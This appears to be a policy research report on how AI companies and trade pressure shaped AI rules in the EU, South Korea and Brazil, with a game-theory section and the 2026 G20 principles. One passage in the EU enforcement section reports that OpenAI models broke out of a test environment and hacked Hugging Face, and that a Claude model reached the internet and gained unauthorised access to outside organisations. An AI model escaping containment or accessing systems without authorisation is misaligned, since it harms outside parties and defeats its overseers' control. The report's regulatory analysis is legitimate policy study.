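| Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral | Signed |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Meta | Refused |

The first row is based on *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a chronology of the drafting. Amazon and IBM also signed the code, and no large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has to show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright rules, and Meta has to do this for everything the code covers.

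The companies had leverage because the Commission would have been embarrassed if no major developer had signed the code. An unnamed civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to concede just enough to get signatures. Before Google signed, it had cast doubt on whether it would. Nemitz and Oueslati thought that the Commission was overestimating the threat of refusal, because it could have made the code generally valid without anyone's signature. Refusing also has a drawback for a company, which still has to obey the Act and must convince the regulator that its own methods are good enough.

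Meta's decision not to sign had little to do with the final wording. Its chief lobbyist had said in February, before the third draft, that the company would not sign without significant changes. Concessions in the later drafts may have persuaded Google to sign, but they did not persuade Meta.

### Did the Digital Omnibus follow Big Tech's wishes?

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the part that amends the AI Act became law in July 2026. It mainly delays the duties for high-risk AI. The duties for uses such as hiring and education will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The duties for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts, will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

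*How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights*, a January 2026 analysis by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares each change in the proposal with what companies and associations had asked for, mostly in public consultation submissions and German lobbying papers. It finds three main matches on the AI Act. CCIA, DigitalEurope and Meta had asked for delay. DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, an association of internet companies, had wanted to end the registration of systems that their makers judge not to be high-risk. Google and ITI had wanted developers of any AI system to be allowed to use sensitive personal data to correct bias, which the Act had allowed only for high-risk systems.

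The comparison is useful because readers can check the quotations themselves, but Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl looked mainly at one side's requests. If the Commission had compared its proposal with what European manufacturers or banks wanted, it would probably have found many matches too. The two groups acknowledge this on data protection, where they think insurers were decisive in one change and note that the German government had pushed for another.

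Some of the matches are also loose. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data if answering took "disproportionate effort". The Commission proposed letting companies refuse when a person "abuses" the right to make such requests. Both changes favour companies, but an official copying Google would have used the "disproportionate effort" test. The analysis dates from January, so it cannot show which proposals survived the next six months of negotiations.

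The Commission told The Brussels Times that it "firmly rejects" the groups' claims and that civil society, small firms and academics had an equal opportunity to contribute. CCIA's European office cited recommendations by former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta to simplify EU rules. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) called the package an "unprecedented rollback" of online rights.

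### Who else wanted a delay?

Comparing the demands for delay is a better test, because the final law contains dates.

| Who asked | What they asked for |
|---|---|
| US government, spring 2025 | Suspend the whole Act until the EU dealt with its concerns |
| Meta, 2025 | Pause the whole Act |
| More than 40 European companies, July 2025 | A two-year pause, including the duties on general-purpose models |
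| CCIA, 2025 | Delay until at least 12 months after guidance, codes or standards |
| DigitalEurope, 2025 | Delay high-risk duties until at least 12 months after standards |
| French and German governments, November 2025 | Delay high-risk duties by 12 months |
| **Final law, July 2026** | **Delays high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products** |

Airbus, Mistral and the chipmaking-equipment firm ASML were among the European companies behind the July 2025 letter, which came a month after Sweden's prime minister called for a pause. The final law is closest to what Paris and Berlin wanted, and further from what Meta and the US government wanted. In some cases it also gave CCIA less than the trade group had asked for. The logging standard is not due until May 2027, and twelve months after that would be May 2028, five months later than the date in the law.

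European governments also had a practical reason for delay, since the standards committee had not finished its work. Given the missing standards and the support for a delay from European industry and several governments, the EU would probably have postponed the high-risk duties even if American companies had said nothing. Those companies may still have affected the length of the delay or made it easier for officials to propose one.

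If American pressure had driven the Omnibus, the duties on general-purpose models would have been the first to go, because they fall mainly on American developers and the US Mission had attacked them directly. But none of the changes to the Act that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl identified affected those duties, the delay does not cover them, and the Commission began to enforce them on schedule in August 2026. This evidence is not conclusive, because most American developers had already signed a code they found acceptable and so may not have pushed very hard. European developers will also benefit if the second part of the Omnibus makes it easier to train models on personal data.

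Legislators even added a ban to the Act on AI apps that create fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month.

### The industry's case on cost

American companies and their supporters argue that the Act costs these companies more than it costs their competitors. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath 2026), written for ITIF, reports that American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03%. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably passed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, seven are American and one is European. Chinese companies sell little in Europe and so avoid most of the cost.

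These figures measure market share, and Nagrath doesn't estimate the cost of compliance. If compliance cost Microsoft $100 million a year, for example, that would be about 0.04% of its $281.7 billion revenue in the 2025 financial year. The same fixed cost would take a far larger share of revenue from a young company that passed the threshold. Chinese developers have low costs, but they also have hardly any European customers.

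The argument about fines is stronger. The Act sets the maximum as a share of a company's worldwide revenue, whatever the size of its AI business. Nagrath notes that AI brought in about $13 billion a year for Microsoft, less than 5% of its revenue. A fine at the top rate of 7% would be nearly $20 billion, more than the AI business brings in. But the 7% rate applies to banned practices such as social scoring. The limit for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models is 3%, or about $8.5 billion for Microsoft, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. Legislators base fines on total revenue so that large companies can't treat them as a minor expense, and the rule applies equally to European groups such as Siemens.

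A member of the European Parliament said the major American firms were complying because the European market was so large and profitable for them, according to MLex's *US AI companies obey EU rules, lawmaker says*. This suggests that the companies can bear the cost.

### What can the Commission do now?

The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, the date set in the Act, although American companies and the US government had argued against those duties for four years. Through its AI Office, the Commission can now demand information from developers, fine them, evaluate their models and restrict the models' sale in the EU.

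Two incidents soon tested the EU's AI rules. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as reported in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

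Virkkunen confirmed that month that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but did not name them. The requests covered external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot escape.

The Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open investigations in December or possibly January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the hacks had affected any organisations in the EU.

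The main legal obstacle is the exemption for research. Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that this puts them outside the Act. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In 2023, when few people expected a model to do serious damage before its release, Microsoft asked for an exemption for models not yet on the market. If the lawyers are right, the Commission will have very little power over what companies' models do in the laboratory, even though it will have full powers over the models they sell in Europe.

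## Did foreign companies change AI rules in South Korea and Brazil?

Foreign companies probably changed some details of South Korea's AI rules, but the biggest concessions they received also had strong support inside Korea. The science ministry deferred fines and narrowed the law's reach, as Korean lawmakers, start-ups and government advisers had wanted. It kept the compute threshold that American associations objected to, and it tightened part of the labelling rules while those associations were lobbying to loosen them. In Brazil, the Senate removed social-media algorithms from the AI bill's high-risk list in 2024. Large American platforms stood to benefit, but there is much less evidence about who persuaded the senators.

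### What the Korean law requires

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Andrews, the Act covers AI systems run from abroad if they affect users or markets in Korea. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry, and the regulatory part sets four main duties. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) translates most of the relevant articles and describes the final decree.

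| Duty | Whom it covers | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies that offer generative or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that the product uses AI, and label what generative AI produces |
| High-impact AI | Companies that offer AI which could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas, such as hiring, lending, medical devices and transport | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records |
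| Safety | Operators of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP that also meet two other tests | Assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, monitor accidents and report to the ministry |
| Local representative | Foreign companies without a Korean office, above a certain size | Appoint a representative in Korea |

A foreign company is large enough to need a representative if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or a million average daily users in Korea, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

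The highest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, that is 0.003% of revenue, whereas the EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3%. A grace period for such small fines saves companies little money. They may benefit more from the ministry's decision to defer most investigations too, because the ministry can also order a company to correct or suspend a service.

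The Act puts its duties on a single category, the "AI business operator", which includes both companies that develop AI and companies that use other companies' AI in their own products or services. The Act does not divide the duties between these two groups, so the ministry had to do that in secondary rules. Much of the foreign lobbying was about this division.

### Why Korea followed Europe and then changed course

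Foreign companies were lobbying long before the vote. In August 2021 BSA asked the Korean government for clearer definitions of users, business operators and high-risk AI, and cautioned it about turning ethical principles into legal rules. The request for clearer definitions had little success. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported criticism in November 2026 that it was still unclear who had which duties.

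Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, explains the choice of a European model mainly by domestic politics. The ministry's AI policy staff come from the part that used to regulate telecoms, and they wanted authority over AI before other ministries could claim it. They also needed support from progressive lawmakers and civic groups, who wanted strong legal safeguards. The civic groups had some success. The ministry had wanted the law to include the principle "allow first, regulate later", but the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it in 2023, and the National Assembly eventually did.

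Park advised the ministry against the EU model in 2021 and later chaired a group whose proposal became the prototype for the government's plan to amend the Act. Park's account of the ministry's motives is therefore that of a critic with a position to defend, but Park was well placed to see how officials made their decisions.

Opinion in Korea had begun to turn against the law before American associations filed their detailed objections. In April 2025 Hwang Jeonga, a member of the National Assembly, introduced a bill to delay the Act by three years. The bill did not win support in committee, and in July the ministry denied reports that it had decided on such a delay. The presidential council on AI strategy also considered delaying the Act. In its action plan, the council criticised the regulatory provisions and the draft rules for lacking clarity and international consistency, and concluded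 that developers should have had more time. It settled for later amendments, partly because a delay would have required consulting the National Assembly.

### What foreign companies asked for

OpenAI, Google and BSA met ministry officials who were drafting the decree. According to Digital Watch's *South Korea faces industry pushback on AI Basic Act*, the three organizations were worried about the definition of high-impact AI and about operators' liability, and asked for a more flexible approach than the EU's. Yoo (2025), in *Trump trade policy now big issue for South Korea's AI policy making*, wrote in April 2025 that the drafters, already under pressure from domestic companies, also had to pay closer attention to what Donald Trump might think of decisions that affected large American technology companies.

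The ministry published a first draft of the decree in September 2025 and a formal draft on 12 November. Between the two, CCIA submitted its detailed filing and BSA submitted its first. *South Korea unveils draft AI decree, plans to suspend fines* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the November draft suspended fines but kept the other regulatory provisions "in defiance of requests from the industry".

BSA filed again on 22 December, the last day for comments. Two days later the ministry announced that it would finalise the decree without major amendments, and rejected calls to suspend the duties (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). BSA's second filing is unlikely to have had much effect on that decision. Officials did promise to reflect as many of the main comments as possible in later notices and guidelines (MLex, 2025, *South Korea says AI Act enforcement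 decree to be finalized soon*). The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*).

The table compares the resulting rules with the main requests in CCIA's October filing and in BSA's published summary of its December filing (BSA, 2025).

| Request | Draft decree, autumn 2025 | Rules from January 2026 | Korean support for the request |
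|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before enforcing (CCIA: 6 to 12 months; BSA: suspend the duties) | Duties start in January 2026, but no fines for at least a year | Same, with most investigations also deferred | Strong: the three-year delay bill and unprepared start-ups |
| Abandon the compute threshold (CCIA) | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | No sign of it among companies |
| Put all three tests for the safety duties in binding text (CCIA) | September: the figure in the decree, the criteria in guidelines | All three in the decree | Unknown |
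| Apply the safety duties to models, not systems (CCIA) | Systems | Systems | Unknown |
| Make deployers, not developers, give notices and labels (CCIA; BSA asked for "appropriate entities") | AI business operators in general | Guidelines assign this to companies that provide AI products or services | Legal scholars wanted clearer roles |
| Withdraw changes that complicate transparency (BSA) | November: an invisible mark also needs a notice that people can perceive | Kept | Unknown |
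| Exempt minor modifications (BSA) | Exceptions for obvious and purely internal uses | Still in dispute | A July 2026 bill would exempt simple edits |
| Apply the high-impact duties to systems, not models (BSA) | Not settled | Guidelines still unclear on general-purpose models | Korean industry also complained about the criteria |
| Publish less about risk management (CCIA) | Key points online, except trade secrets | No major change announced | Unknown |

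The last column is the weakest because Korean companies' views are known mostly from surveys and press reports, which seldom discuss the Act article by article. According to Park, Korea's large platforms, such as Naver and Kakao, liked the Act's support for industry but worried about its rules. Start-ups complained of burdens they did not feel ready for. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that Korean industry was still unhappy with the criteria for high-impact AI six months after the Act took effect.

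### The clearest match

The safety duties show the closest match between a request and a result. The September draft gave the 10²⁶ figure and provided for further standards based on technology and risk. CCIA asked the ministry to move "the three definitional criteria" out of its guidelines and into binding text. The final decree contains all three: a system must have used at least 10²⁶ FLOP in training, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect life, safety or basic rights.

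Having the criteria in the decree helps a developer above the threshold, which can now cite the decree when it argues that its system doesn't meet one of the other tests. But the criteria were the ministry's own, and CCIA only wanted them in a more authoritative place. The ministry also didn't copy CCIA's proposed text, which would have put the criteria in a ministerial notice that ranks below the decree. Others may have asked for the same change, since the safety duties were among the five subjects that drew the most comments.

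### Where the rules went against them

The labelling rules moved away from what foreign companies wanted. The September draft let companies mark AI-generated content in a form that either people or machines could recognise, and the ministry indicated that an invisible watermark would be enough, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. The November draft allowed machine-readable marks only if companies also included a notice for people. Park attributes this to the chair of the National Assembly's science committee, who told the ministry to require at least one visible or audible notice. BSA's request to withdraw amendments that complicated transparency was probably aimed at this change, but the ministry kept the change.

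Companies had more success with the guidelines. After about four months of comments, the ministry revised the transparency guidelines more than any others, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. Content that stays inside a service, such as a chatbot's replies, now needs only a flexible notice, such as a logo on the screen. Stricter rules apply once a user can download or share it. This partly met CCIA's earlier request that one clear notice satisfy several requirements. Korean services also benefit, and the ministry may have listened to them.

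The ministry also narrowed the high-impact category, but not in the way that CCIA wanted. Its guidelines cover mostly fully automated uses, and the ministry acknowledged that few existing products other than highly automated cars would qualify. The guidelines also treat many businesses that use AI as "users" whom the law protects. In Park's example, one company develops hiring software, another resells it, and an employer uses it to assess job applicants. The EU's law requires the developer and the employer to protect the applicant, while the Korean guidelines require the developer and the reseller to protect the employer.

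CCIA had asked for "user" to mean the person who finally receives the product, and for the main duties to fall on deployers. The ministry did nearly the opposite, sparing Korean hospitals, banks and employers while adding some burden for developers, both foreign and Korean. Park reports that the ministry was concerned about the burden on Korean industry as a whole. If it had mainly been trying to please American developers, it would probably have divided the duties differently.

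The rule on local representatives changed in foreign companies' favour. In the November draft, a company could need a representative if the ministry had asked it for data after an incident. In the final decree, this condition applies only to a company with a history of fines under the Act, which will be rare while the ministry is not collecting fines. Neither CCIA's filing nor BSA's main recommendations discussed the rule. ITIF had asked the National Assembly to remove the revenue and user thresholds, but they stayed. The associations seem not to have requested the change, though a researcher who looked only at the final text could easily credit them with it.

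### Was the threshold aimed at American companies?

In a November 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT explained the 10²⁶ figure by citing "the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard" and progress in technology. It noted that the EU's threshold is 10²⁵ and that California's frontier AI law uses 10²⁶. Korea chose the more lenient figure, although it had modelled much of the Act on the EU's.

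Very few systems seem to reach the threshold. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but calls such forecasts speculative. No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park wrote in 2026. Newer models may have passed it, but they would also have to meet the other two tests.

CCIA argued in its October complaint that the threshold could conflict with Korea's commitments at the WTO and under its free trade agreement with the United States. In January 2026, it listed "discriminatory computational thresholds in South Korea" for USTR among measures that "target U.S. digital service providers specifically". The ministry had already settled the figure and refused CCIA's request, so CCIA was now asking the U.S. government for help.

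The complaint is hard to reconcile with the threshold's origin. California applies the same threshold to many of the same companies at home, though its law covers models and Korea's covers whole systems. CCIA is right that only American systems appear to qualify, but a lower threshold would have covered more non-American companies. Of the 12 developers that ITIF counted above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, five are not American. Korea's higher threshold makes the list more heavily American by exempting many developers, including several American ones.

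CCIA has a better argument that training compute is a poor measure of risk. Park, who does not speak for American companies, also wants the threshold reconsidered, because the computation a model uses while answering now adds a good deal to its abilities. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, published in September 2025, proposed that Korea's AI safety institute test models after release instead. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate training compute before it starts, while tests after release come too late to prevent some kinds of harm.

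The ministry could not have dropped the compute criterion by itself, because the criterion is in the Act and the decree sets only the amount. ITIF sent its request to the National Assembly, which can change the Act. CCIA asked the ministry to abandon thresholds altogether, but its fallback requests were more realistic.

USTR doesn't seem to have taken up the complaint in its 2026 NTE report, its main list of trade barriers. In the Korean chapter, it objected to the tenders for AI chips, security rules for cloud services, Korean encryption standards and limits on exporting location data, according to The Asia Business Daily. American officials may still have brought up the threshold in private talks, but in public they gave more weight to rules that kept American companies out of Korean contracts than to safety duties.

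### Too weak for some Koreans

Korean civic groups thought the ministry had already given industry too much. When it published the November draft, they called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry complained that the rules would hurt competitiveness, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*. One of the civic groups' main objections was that the safety management duties covered too little. Four groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, had wanted the Act to ban some uses of AI, as the EU does, and to protect everyone affected by a system, not only its users. In December, the National Human Rights Commission asked for a stronger decree.

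The ministry's own documents give the critics some support. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes the ministry's aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". CCIA had also asked for a moratorium, but the ministry had its own reasons. It presented the decree as minimal regulation meant to help make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and it still refused to suspend the duties.

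Within about two months of that compromise, the ministry had opened a formal review with industry, academics and civil society (MLex, *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*). 이 (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*, described a group of 50 people in three panels and a smaller team that began drafting amendments in September. Where the panels disagree sharply, the team may write two versions of an article. The ministry planned to pursue the reform in the last quarter of 2026.

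South Korean lawmakers have proposed loosening some of the AI Basic Act's rules and tightening others. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling, much as BSA had asked. Another would divide the labelling duty, with developers applying machine-readable marks and service providers applying visible ones, but CCIA wanted developers to have no labelling duty. Other bills would let the government designate high-risk models that threaten national security, or extend the duties for high-impact AI to systems that assign work to employees.

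The review gives foreign companies another chance to influence the law. In August, BSA cited it when asking the ministry to postpone its notice on the safety duties, arguing in *Comments on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) that companies would otherwise have to prepare for rules that might soon change. That concern is reasonable, but a postponement would also leave the largest developers without detailed safety requirements for longer. In November, the presidential council decided that the government should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new AI laws, according to 김's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026). Any new duties for frontier developers are therefore likely to come through the same process.

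### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, grew out of the work of a Senate-appointed panel of legal experts. The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced it in May 2023. Like the EU's and Korea's laws, it sorts AI systems partly by risk, but it goes further than Korea's by banning some uses and giving rights to people affected by AI decisions.

The Senate approved a revised version on 10 December 2024, after the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, negotiated changes with other senators. The most important change for foreign companies was the removal of the algorithms that social networks use to select and recommend content from the high-risk list. Meta and Google had an obvious interest in this. Opposition senators had also pressed for it, and many of them saw the high-risk listing as a threat to free speech online. They might well have demanded the change even without company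 lobbying.

The Senate did, however, keep a provision that developers should pay copyright holders for works used to train commercial AI systems. Brazilian artists and media companies supported it, while many technology companies opposed it. Brazil's National Confederation of Industry also thought the bill would burden companies too heavily, and it wanted lighter rules for developers. On that point Brazilian manufacturers and American model makers had similar interests, much as European and American companies did in Brussels.

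The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which was still reviewing it when Park wrote in 2026. It is unclear whether the Chamber has voted since. If the Chamber changes the text, the bill has to return to the Senate, so companies could again lobby over the copyright provision and the high-risk list.

### Trade pressure, domestic industry or the government's own aims?

In Korea, the government's own aims explain more than foreign lobbying does. The ministry wanted a law in force that it could call friendly to industry, and a decree that kept the duties but postponed the fines served both aims. Domestic industry made the second aim more urgent, and the presidential council's criticism shows how much support loosening the rules had within the government. Park believes Seoul considered American companies' views carefully because of its alliance with the United States, possible trade disputes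 and its need for American technology. That may have helped keep the rules light, but it did not remove the two duties that matter most to foreign companies, the threshold and the local representative.

Trade pressure may still have influenced decisions without leaving a written record. Officials could have chosen 10²⁶ over 10²⁵ to avoid a complaint from Washington, because they wanted rules that covered only the few most powerful systems, or because an American number was easy to defend. The ministry's press release is consistent with all three explanations. If the figure was meant to prevent a dispute, it did not stop CCIA from complaining.

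Trade pressure is a poor explanation for the Senate's changes in Brazil. The Senate voted before Trump returned to office and seven months before the US Trade Representative opened its Section 301 case against Brazil in July 2025. Domestic politics, and possibly lobbying by the platforms, fit the timing better. The Chamber of Deputies, by contrast, has been working amid American tariffs and pressure on its members from Brazilian artists and manufacturers. If it weakens the copyright provision, identifying which of these pressures was responsible will be much harder.

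## What does this mean for international coordination on frontier model safety?

Cross-border lobbying can help governments agree on safety rules for frontier models, because a company that sells in many countries would rather write one safety report than a different one for each. It can also keep governments from agreeing if a powerful country treats a safety rule as something to bargain away in a tariff dispute. So far there is more evidence that it helps than that it harms, but it has mostly helped with paperwork such as safety plans and incident reports. Governments have made much less progress on compulsory testing. In 2026 several leading developers asked the US government for independent testing while it was urging other countries to regulate lightly.

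### Why lobbying might help

A developer subject to AI rules in the EU, South Korea and California will usually design one internal process that meets all three. It then has a reason to ask the next government to accept the same documents, as CCIA did when it asked South Korea to recognise compliance with equivalent foreign rules. A ministry with few AI specialists may welcome a format that already works elsewhere.

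Company practice has also spread into law. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks. These describe how a developer will test for severe risks and at what level of risk it would hold a model back. The EU's Code of Practice and California's frontier AI law later required similar documents. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes guidance on these frameworks, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Regulators in several countries could therefore draw on the same industry material.

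The weakness of this argument is that companies mostly promote in other countries the rules they find acceptable. CCIA wanted Korea to drop a compute threshold set at the same level as California's, so its interest in uniform rules did not extend to a rule it disliked.

### Why it might hurt

The opposing argument is that exporters facing a tariff threat will urge their own ministers to give up the safety rule. Other governments see this and expect the same treatment, so each has a reason to wait for another to adopt the rule first. Even a government that wants the rule may delay it so that it can offer to drop it as a concession later.

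Canada gave up its digital tax to keep trade talks going, and the British government reportedly delayed an AI bill to align with the United States. But there is no documented case of a government trading a frontier safety rule for tariff relief. Korea kept its threshold despite CCIA's appeal to USTR, and the EU began enforcing its duties on general-purpose models on schedule. These are only two cases, and if a government decided not to draft a rule for fear of tariffs, there would be no record of it.

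### How much the rules already have in common

| | Which models | Safety plan | Incidents and results | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (safety chapter) | Models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Required | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Required in many cases |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Systems above 10²⁶ FLOP that meet two other tests | Required as part of risk management | Monitor accidents and report to the ministry | Not among the main duties |
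| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers must publish one | Report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators |
| Seoul commitments | Each company decides | Companies promise to publish one | No fixed deadline | Where appropriate |

American states have moved in the same direction. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois and finds that all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But the details differ. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth of California's normal limit. A company can easily handle this by meeting the shortest deadline and sending every regulator the same facts. It can also apply the EU's lower compute threshold everywhere, if it is willing to assess more models than Korea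 or California requires.

The four agree least on testing. None makes a government's own test a condition of release, and only the EU code generally expects outsiders to evaluate the model. Their common ground therefore supports the optimistic argument for documents but provides little evidence about tests. It is also hard to attribute this common ground to lobbying, because the Korean ministry cited the American standard to explain its 10²⁶ figure, which American associations opposed.

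Much also depends on how officials apply these laws. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. If California accepted vague safety frameworks, a developer could offer the same document in Seoul.

Governments compare tests through their own channel, an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that evaluate advanced models. Ten members, including the EU, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, launched it in November 2024. China was not a member. In joint exercises, several institutes have tested the same model and compared methods. The British and American institutes also jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024. The companies gave access voluntarily, so these exercises show that governments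 can share the technical work when developers cooperate. The institutes' ability to work with a developer that refuses access is untested.

### A small game

The following game uses invented numbers as an illustration. Two countries each choose whether to require safety tests before a company may release a frontier model. If both require them, each gains 2. If only one does, it loses 1, because companies launch elsewhere first and untested models still reach its citizens. The other country gains 1, because it attracts the launches and benefits a little from its neighbour's tests. If neither requires tests, both get 0. In each cell, country A's payoff comes first.

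| | B requires tests | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires tests** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **A does not** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Joint testing and no testing are both stable. If one country drops its tests while the other keeps them, its payoff falls from 2 to 1, and if one country starts testing alone, its payoff falls from 0 to −1. Each government's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will require tests with probability *q*, testing is worth 2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1 to A and not testing is worth *q*, so testing is better when *q* is above one half.

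Now suppose a third country imposes a trade penalty of 3 on any country that requires tests.

| | B requires tests | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires tests** | −1, −1 | −4, 1 |
| **A does not** | 1, −4 | 0, 0 |

Joint testing ends because each country is better off without tests, whatever the other does. A promise to test would not help, because both countries now prefer no testing (0) to joint testing (−1). The penalty would end joint testing even if it fell only on A, since A would drop its tests and B would then do the same to avoid testing alone.

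With a smaller penalty of 0.5, joint testing is still stable, but A will start only if it is more than 75% sure that B will too. Any penalty above 1 makes dropping out the better choice. Between 1 and 2, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from testing together but each gains more by leaving the other to do it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses that term for the companies' own problem. For policy, reassurance may be enough in the original game, while a prisoner's dilemma needs some way to punish whoever drops out.

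The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If governments believed that joint testing prevented a disaster and was worth 5 to each of them, a penalty of 3 would leave 2, which is still more than the 1 a country gets by dropping out. A serious incident could therefore make governments less willing to drop out. The game also leaves out that real governments deal with each other repeatedly and can retaliate with tariffs of their own.

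### What the United States told the G20

On 1 and 2 September 2026, the United States hosted G20 technology and commerce ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The US wanted members to take a hands-off approach, and a White House official said it would press them not to set up new organisations to oversee AI, according to a Reuters report, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (Geo News, 2026). In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, Stan (2026) called this position procedural because it targeted the bodies that could write rules and proposed no rules of its own.

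All G20 members, including China, Russia and the EU, endorsed the Carolina Principles. A Bloomberg report in The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), said the principles called on members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies. The adopted text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), has no such clause. Ministers agreed to focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address" and to weigh the downsides of adopting technology late. They also called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing emerging technologies. It is unclear whether other members refused the clause on regulators or Washington dropped it.

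The principles are not binding, and their wording leaves regulators a lot of room. The EU can describe the AI Act as filling a gap in existing law, and Korea can do the same for its Act. The sentence about sovereignty works against a joint international regulator, but a government could also quote it to Washington when American officials object to its rules. The Commission sent its first formal requests to frontier developers in October, a month after endorsing the principles. Stan thinks the language will matter more over time, as officials cite it at home to justify doing less. Leaders were due to consider the principles at their December summit in Florida.

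The G20 ministers' separate statement could matter for trade disputes. The ministers affirmed that technical standards and regulations should avoid "unnecessary obstacles to international trade". They also committed to identifying market-access barriers, such as non-voluntary technology transfer requirements. Although they wrote that passage about industrial supply chains, an American official could cite it against a government that wanted to inspect model weights.

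The companies' messages to ministers differed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave product safety to companies. Elon Musk criticised EU rules for inhibiting progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged countries to use AI but added that "worry is warranted", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further and urged governments to set up safety testing.

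Geo News noted that the American goals largely matched what the biggest AI companies want, but that doesn't show who persuaded whom. The administration had made the same case in Paris in early 2025, and it has its own reason to keep other countries using American technology while Chinese models improve. Not every government accepted the American emphasis. Canada planned to argue for public trust and safety, and the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said after the meeting that governments should prepare together for attacks by rogue models. Two weeks later, House Democrats were circulating a letter urging President Trump to lead an effort towards a global framework (Gold, 2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*).

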